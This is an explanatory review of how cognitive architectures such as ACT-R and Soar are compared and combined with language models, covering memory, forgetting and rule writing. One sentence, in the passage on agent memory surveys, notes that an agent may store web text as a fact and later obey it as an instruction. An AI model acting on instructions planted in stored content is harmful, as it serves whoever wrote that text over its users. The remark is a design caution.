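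A built model of forgetting explains each error, and the explanation should also apply to conditions nobody has tested. But someone has to write the model, usually a separate one for each task. Centaur covered 160 experiments with one procedure, but it needs examples of how people behave, and it is least reliable in situations those examples don't cover.

A model can combine the two approaches. RTNet, a neural network that Farshad Rafiei and colleagues described in 2024, learns to recognise images by training, but its designers also built in a mechanism that gathers evidence over time until there is enough to decide. This mechanism makes it slower on hard images. RTNet's accuracy and response times were similar to those of 60 students.

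### An experiment that could separate them

A fair contest would need a new task with conditions unlike those in Psych-101. For example, people could memorise invented sentences about characters and places, with some characters in one sentence and others in three. One group would take the test after 100 seconds and another after 1,000. Half of each group would have unlimited time to answer and half would have 1.2 seconds. Both teams of modellers would see the results for people tested after 100 seconds with unlimited time, then publish predictions for the other conditions before anyone collected data on them.

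ACT-R's equations predict that if people study the sentences in one short burst and the noise is 0.4, recall of a sentence should drop from 80% after 100 seconds to about 18% after 1,000 seconds. The modeller can't adjust the threshold to fit the later result, because the first group's results have already fixed it. If the real figure were 50%, the standard equation would be wrong for this task.

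The 1.2-second time limit should reduce accuracy most when a character appears in several sentences, because the ACT-R model needed less time than that for the easiest sentences in the original fan-effect experiment and more for the hardest. The limit should also reduce accuracy more after the longer delay, because weak memories take longer to retrieve. ACT-R doesn't specify what people do when time runs out, so the modeller would have to decide in advance whether they guess.

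Centaur would get the first group's results as transcripts, with the delay and the time limit described in words. It has no clock and its memory of the sentences doesn't fade, so it could rely only on what it learned in training about how people forget and hurry. It would probably predict that both conditions make people worse, so the test would be whether it correctly predicted how much worse. The test should also require it to generate whole sessions without seeing each person's earlier answers.

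The organisers could then give Centaur transcripts from increasing numbers of people in the new conditions and count how many it needs to predict errors better than ACT-R. If it needs none, modellers would have little reason to build in human limits just to predict errors. If it needs hundreds from every condition, ACT-R would be the better tool for situations where no data exist yet, such as a car that is still being designed. Testing Llama too would show whether Centaur's training on ten million human choices helps with a kind of pressure that few of them involved.

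## Putting language models inside cognitive architectures

Language models and cognitive architectures have roughly opposite weaknesses. A language model has broad knowledge and understands ordinary English, but after its release it doesn't learn anything permanently from a single event. A Soar agent can learn a permanent rule from one experience, but people have to write most of the knowledge it starts with. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why AI researchers lost interest in architectures. Architectures need handwritten rules, and they work only where someone can describe the situation in logical terms, such as "block A is on block B". A language model can help with both problems because it works on any text and has already learned a great deal from it.

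Researchers have combined language models with cognitive architectures in three ways. Some let a Soar agent query a language model. Others use the language model to control the agent and add memories and a decision loop copied from cognitive architectures. A third group uses language models to write ACT-R and Soar programs.

### A Soar agent that asks for advice

Soar's robot learner Rosie needs a person to describe the goal of each new task. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, got most of these descriptions from a language model instead. Their Soar agent controls a simulated one-armed robot. In the largest test, it has to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, and it needs a goal for each one, such as the mug being in the cupboard with the door closed. It finds a goal in six steps:

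1. The agent fills in a template with the task and the object, adds examples of goals it can understand, and gets many likely answers from GPT-3.
2. It simulates using each answer, checking that it can parse the sentence, see every object mentioned and move what needs moving.
3. If an answer fails, it sends the answer back with the reason, such as "Cannot see a cabinet", and gets new ones.
4. It has GPT-4 pick the most reasonable of the answers that pass.
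5. If a user is available, it asks for a yes or no.
6. It plans how to reach the goal, and chunking turns the successful plan into rules.

The checks matter because, in the kitchen, over 70% of GPT-3's answers would have failed if the robot had acted on them, and only 13% fitted both the situation and the user's preferences.

| Task | Completed without help: simple prompting | Completed without help: full method | Words from the user with help: simple prompting | Words from the user with help: full method |
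| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Without the checks, collecting more answers and having GPT-4 choose among them was no better than simple prompting on any task and worse on two. The checks were therefore essential, and they relied on the agent's knowledge of its own body and surroundings. Many of the remaining mistakes in the kitchen came from missing context. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume, among other things, that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%.

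Both methods completed every task with a user's help, but that success is limited evidence for the methods because the user rejects wrong goals and supplies the right one if every suggestion is wrong. More usefully, the full method reduced most of the user's work to answering yes or no. When the user gave the agent the same task a second time, two words of instruction were enough, and the agent did everything correctly without consulting a language model. In the kitchen, however, the full method used more than three times as much language-model text as simple prompting. Most of the figures come from a single run.

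In *CogRec*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a Soar agent that recommends films and other products and calls a language model when it reaches an impasse. Suppose one rule suggests *Dune* because the user likes science fiction, and another suggests *The Godfather* because of its ratings. Soar can't choose between them, so it sends the language model, DeepSeek-V3, the user's history, the candidates and the cause of the impasse. The program turns the answer and its stated reasons into a new rule, which Soar can use next time without calling the language model.

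On a standard set of film ratings, the combined system's top ten suggestions included the target item 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1% for Soar with about 20 handwritten rules. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the language model, which also wrote the combined system's initial set of about 500 rules. When Hu and colleagues turned chunking off, performance fell to near that of DeepSeek-V3 alone.

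They consider the agent's reasoning far more trustworthy than an explanation a model gives after the fact, but the conditions of each new rule come from that kind of explanation. Ordinary chunking traces the steps that actually produced a result. Here, Soar has only the language model's account of those steps, which may be incomplete.

Other plans for Soar are at an earlier stage. Laird, Wray and colleagues have explored training a neural network inside Soar on the agent's experiences as they happen, which would give it a new kind of memory. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar robot whose language model would translate speech into symbols, supply common sense and turn symbols back into speech, but its developers had integrated little of this.

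### Language models with borrowed memories

Sumers and colleagues' framework, CoALA, puts the language model at the centre. It starts from an analogy with production rules, some of the earliest of which rewrote strings of text. A language model that receives a text X and continues it with Y is in effect applying the rule

X → X Y

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so it acts like an enormous set of rules that nobody wrote down. Production rules needed an architecture to control which of them applied and when, and Sumers and colleagues think language models could use the same kind of control.

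A CoALA agent has the same four kinds of memory as Soar. It builds each prompt from its working memory, and its procedural memory consists of the language model's weights and the agent's code. As in Soar, the agent proposes and evaluates actions on each cycle, then carries one out. An action can affect the world or store something in long-term memory.

One proposed example is a shop assistant. Its semantic memory is a read-only list of the goods for sale. Its episodic memory records each customer's purchases and conversations, and the agent can read it and add to it. If a customer who once returned narrow shoes asks for a new pair, the agent could retrieve that episode, reject narrow options and then store the customer's choice.

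CoALA is a way of describing and planning agents, not an experiment. It fits some existing agents well. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, saves each skill it learns as a piece of code, and its program for fighting zombies can call its program for making a stone sword. This is fairly close to chunking in Soar. But most agents in 2023 proposed a single action and took it, without comparing options as Soar does on every decision.

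*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering distinctions between kinds of memory that architecture researchers spent decades working out, but without keeping the memories separate. Soar stores rules, facts and experiences separately. A language-model agent often keeps all three as text in one store, distinguished only by labels. An agent might, for example, save a sentence from a web page as a fact and later follow it as an instruction.

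Agents also learn from their own runs. The system in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) has a language model review each finished task, infer which decisions led to the outcome, and store tips for next time. It learns from both failures and successes, including successes that took unnecessary steps. This is more flexible than Soar's chunking, which learns only from reasoning in a substate, but the quality of the tips depends on how well the model guesses what caused the result.

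*Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) calls ACT-R and Soar complex and rigid. It borrows their functions but not their structure, and lets the system add, remove or swap modules depending on how well they perform. That may be good engineering, but an architecture in Newell's sense is the part of a system that stays fixed, and a design whose modules can change does not specify what a mind must contain.

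### Whether forgetting helps

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) gives three reasons for an agent to forget rather than save everything: irrelevant memories dilute search results, storage grows, and old memories crowd recent ones out of the limited text the model can read. Several designers have borrowed from ACT-R to decide what to drop. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) uses ACT-R's activation equation with a decay rate between 0.3 and 0.7, alongside a simpler forgetting curve that never falls below a minimum.

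*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) simplifies the equation to

B = ln(n + 1) − d × ln(t + 1) + β × κ

where n is the number of times the memory has proved useful, t the time since a use that counted, d the decay rate, and κ the memory's importance, with weight β. If d is 0.5, a memory with three successful uses, the last of them 99 seconds ago, scores −0.92 before the importance term. The formula ignores when the earlier uses happened, whereas ACT-R counts the age of every use. On the other hand, counting only successful uses should avoid ACT-R's problem of retrieving the same unread message repeatedly.

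The full score adds terms for relevance, links to other memories and the reliability of the source, and subtracts points for contradictions and staleness. It also includes ACT-R's random noise, which a programmer can set to zero. The paper states that its formula is "not a cognitive-equivalence claim".

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* is less careful. Its memories decay exponentially, although a power function fits Ebbinghaus's forgetting data much better. It also claims that its strength formula produces the spacing effect because each use adds less strength than the one before. But the spacing effect depends on the gaps between repetitions, and the formula includes only their number.

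The evidence that forgetting improves an agent's answers is thin. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) built a system with six mechanisms modelled on human memory, including forgetting through interference and a process like consolidation during sleep. It answered 70.1% of questions about 475 past chat sessions correctly, about the same as searching the raw record (71.2%). On a smaller set of 50 sessions, recall of users' preferences improved by 13.3 percentage points. On a log of software problems, the system shrank the store by 58%, and most of what it kept was worth keeping. But both gains came from merging duplicates, not from forgetting over time.

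*CAMeR* (2026) tried to learn a separate decay rate for each memory, but this did not beat a single rate of 0.99 per step, which leaves about 37% of a memory's weight after 100 steps. Comparisons across systems are also unreliable. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) notes that developers of earlier systems compared versions using separate runs, so some of the reported differences may not come from the memory design.

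So far, forgetting has mainly saved space. This fits Anderson's argument that human forgetting is a sensible way to limit the effort of searching a large memory, but it doesn't show that agents need ACT-R's particular curve.

### Language models that write the models

Writing rules for ACT-R or Soar takes expertise and time, so a language model that could do it would remove one of the main obstacles to using them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, tested this on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. (Fill the small jug and empty it into the large one, then do the same again. The large jug fills up and leaves 1 litre behind.)

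Given only a description of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max never produced working Soar rules. With one example, Gemini succeeded on 55% of the puzzles and Qwen-Max on 66%. The example was a basic set of handwritten rules that solved 84% of the puzzles, so the models would have done better by copying it and changing the numbers.

Yuan and colleagues then had one language model write rules with the help of Soar's documentation, ran the rules in Soar, and gave the results to a second model, which suggested corrections. After repeated rounds, this method solved 86% of the puzzles with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91% with Qwen-Max. Without the second model's corrections, success fell by 23 percentage points. Qwen-Max's rules took about 16 decision cycles on average, compared with about 27,000 for the handwritten rules and a minimum of 8.

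Most of that last gap comes from how basic the handwritten rules were. One trick the system discovered was to avoid returning to earlier states, which Ganeriwala and colleagues' handwritten Soar water-jug model also does. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are much tidier than real problems, that the repeated rounds are expensive, and that a new round doesn't always improve the rules.

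In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT translate a small counting model between ACT-R and Soar. They used versions 3.5 and 4o, so translations by current language models would probably need less correction.

| Direction | Attempts | Initial syntax errors | Average rounds of correction | Success after two rounds |
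| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT-R to Soar | 6 | 67% | 2.5 | 100% |
| Soar to ACT-R | 6 | 72% | 2.2 | 100% |

These figures are hard to interpret. No share of six attempts comes to 72%, so the error rates must measure something else. The averages are also above two, although every attempt supposedly succeeded after two rounds. ChatGPT's typical errors were putting information in the wrong part of a buffer, writing malformed items for Soar's working memory, leaving out conditions, and using buffers that don't exist. Experts had to find and explain these errors.

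Some of the difficulty comes from differences between the architectures. An ACT-R version has to specify explicitly what Soar does automatically at an impasse, and one ACT-R rule may have to become several Soar operators.

Ganeriwala and colleagues accepted a translation if it ran, kept the logic of the task and counted correctly. That test is reasonable for an agent but poor for a theory of people, because a translated model could count correctly and still lose the original's timing and errors. For example, the fan effect follows from ACT-R's equations, but their handwritten Soar version imitates it by requiring extra decision cycles when several memories match.

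Language models can also write cognitive models outside ACT-R and Soar, where the typical fault is different. A model may use information a person couldn't have had yet, such as the result of a gamble they haven't chosen. Such a model could fit the data extremely well but wouldn't explain the person's behavior. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check that removes these models.

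### Whether stronger models need the structure

Language-model agents now have separate memories, a decision loop and ways to learn from single events, much as Soar does. This gives the architecture programme only limited support. Many designers took these parts directly from ACT-R and Soar, so the similarity isn't independent evidence, and almost any program that runs for a long time needs a store and a loop.

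Language agents built on cognitive architectures mostly don't reproduce human limits. They have no close equivalent of ACT-R's one-chunk buffers or its serial bottleneck. Sumers and colleagues note that a digital agent can open a million web pages or copy itself to try different approaches at the same time.

Language models have their own limit, the context window, which is the amount of text they can process at once. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) treats it as an agent's short-term memory. Unlike a person, whose memory of a page fades gradually, an agent loses the page completely once it drops out of the window, unless it has saved notes. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found some human-like behaviour within the window. GPT-J recalled the beginning and end of a list best and forgot mainly through interference, not decay. The paper attributes most of these similarities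 to patterns in the training text and suggests that only the interference might come from the network's design.

Sceptics can go further and argue, in the spirit of Sutton's bitter lesson, that stronger models will make the added structure unnecessary. Researchers had to add reinforcement learning to get GPT-2 to choose actions, while GPT-4 could check and improve its own work fairly reliably. Sumers and colleagues considered the possibility that a later model could keep its whole history in a very long context and simulate memory and decision-making there, or do all of this inside its network. They thought this unlikely in the near future, but expected longer contexts to make long-term memory less important.

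Several of the results above favour the sceptics. Soar's checks were valuable in the kitchen task because GPT-3 gave many unusable answers, and a current model would probably give fewer. In the film experiment, the architecture improved on the language model alone by about two percentage points. The elaborate memory system tied with a plain search of the raw record.

The best evidence on the other side is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with feedback from Soar, wrote better rules than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from one example. But the larger model had no chance to run its rules and fix them, which coding agents now do routinely, so the experiment shows the value of feedback more than of Soar. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) argues that an agent's competence increasingly shows in the whole process of acting, observing and revising,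 rather than in any single response. If so, the system around the model still matters, but it may not need to be modeled on the mind.

The sceptical argument is weakest on lasting memory. As long as developers keep a model's connections fixed after release, an agent has to store what it learns outside the model to use it later. A folder of notes may be enough, but the model has to read the notes and work out what to do each time. Kirk and colleagues' agent instead turned its experience into rules, so it didn't need the language model at all on its second attempt at the kitchen task.
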